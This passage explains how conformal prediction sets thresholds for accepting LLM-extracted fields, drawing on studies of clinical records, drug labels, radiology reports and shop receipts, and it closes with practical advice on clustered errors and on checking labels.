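An entailment probability doesn't directly give the chance that a field is wrong. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, avoids this problem by setting the threshold from labelled examples. The developer chooses a limit, such as 5% wrong fields among those accepted, and the method finds a threshold that should keep the error rate within that limit on average. This works only if future fields resemble the labelled ones.

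*Conformal Prediction and Verification of Large Language Model Extractions in EHR Data* (Kim, Foty and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to information extracted from the records of 10,000 visits to 898 clinical practices. An LLM judge, not an entailment model, verified the extractions. A follow-up by two members of the team, *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026), shows how much the choice of threshold matters. The score in the follow-up is the extractor's confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the words it wrote. The researchers used half the labelled items to set the threshold and the other half to test it.

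A field can be too unreliable to accept automatically even when the overall error rate is low. Of 110,664 items extracted from US drug labels, only 2.3% were wrong, so a single threshold with a 5% error limit accepted them all. That included items from the section on use in children, where about a quarter were wrong. With a separate threshold for each section, the method rejected all the items on use in children, 59.8% of those on drug interactions and none of those on adverse reactions.

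Radiology reports were harder. With a 10% limit on errors among accepted items, the method rejected 59.3% of GPT-4.1's items but 19.6% of Llama 4 Maverick's, although the two models extracted about equally well. Llama's confidence was a better guide to its errors. Findings that the radiologist had described as uncertain failed completely with both models. Error rates among accepted items were slightly over the limit, at 12.4% for GPT-4.1 and 13.0% for Llama, so a promised limit still needs testing on fresh data.

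Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, investigated why such promises fail, using 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 shop receipts. Only 49.0% of the fields were correct. Gurram combined five signals into one score, including an entailment score for each value against the part of the receipt it came from, and found three problems:

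- Errors cluster within documents. Because of this, the labelled fields carried only about half as much information as the same number of unrelated fields.
- Fitting the combined score and its threshold on the same fields makes the system overconfident. With a 10% limit, 12.7% of accepted fields were wrong.
- Many fields can have exactly the same score, and a threshold has to accept or reject them all together. This happened when a fault set every entailment score to zero.

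Fitting the score and the threshold on separate documents lowered the error rate to 9.6%, but the system then accepted only 31.8% of the fields. The 9.6% was an average, and the error rate exceeded 10% in almost half of the test runs. Under a much stricter guarantee that accounted for clustering, the system accepted only 6.0% of the fields.

The entailment score made little difference to the best version of the system, which accepted 32.6% of fields without it. It mattered more in a simpler scoring model, which accepted 13.4% of fields with working entailment scores and 3.7% when they were all zero. It helped there partly by separating fields that would otherwise have had the same score.

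Calls probably have the clustering problem too, since one bad line can cause errors in many fields. Developers should put all the fields from a call in the same half of their labelled data, and judge whether they have enough data by the number of calls as well as the number of fields. They should also check the labels themselves. When three people reviewed 149 of the receipt fields that Gurram's system had accepted, they found two errors (1.3%), far below the 10% limit. The automatic labels had marked many correct values as wrong, which made the threshold stricter than it needed to be.
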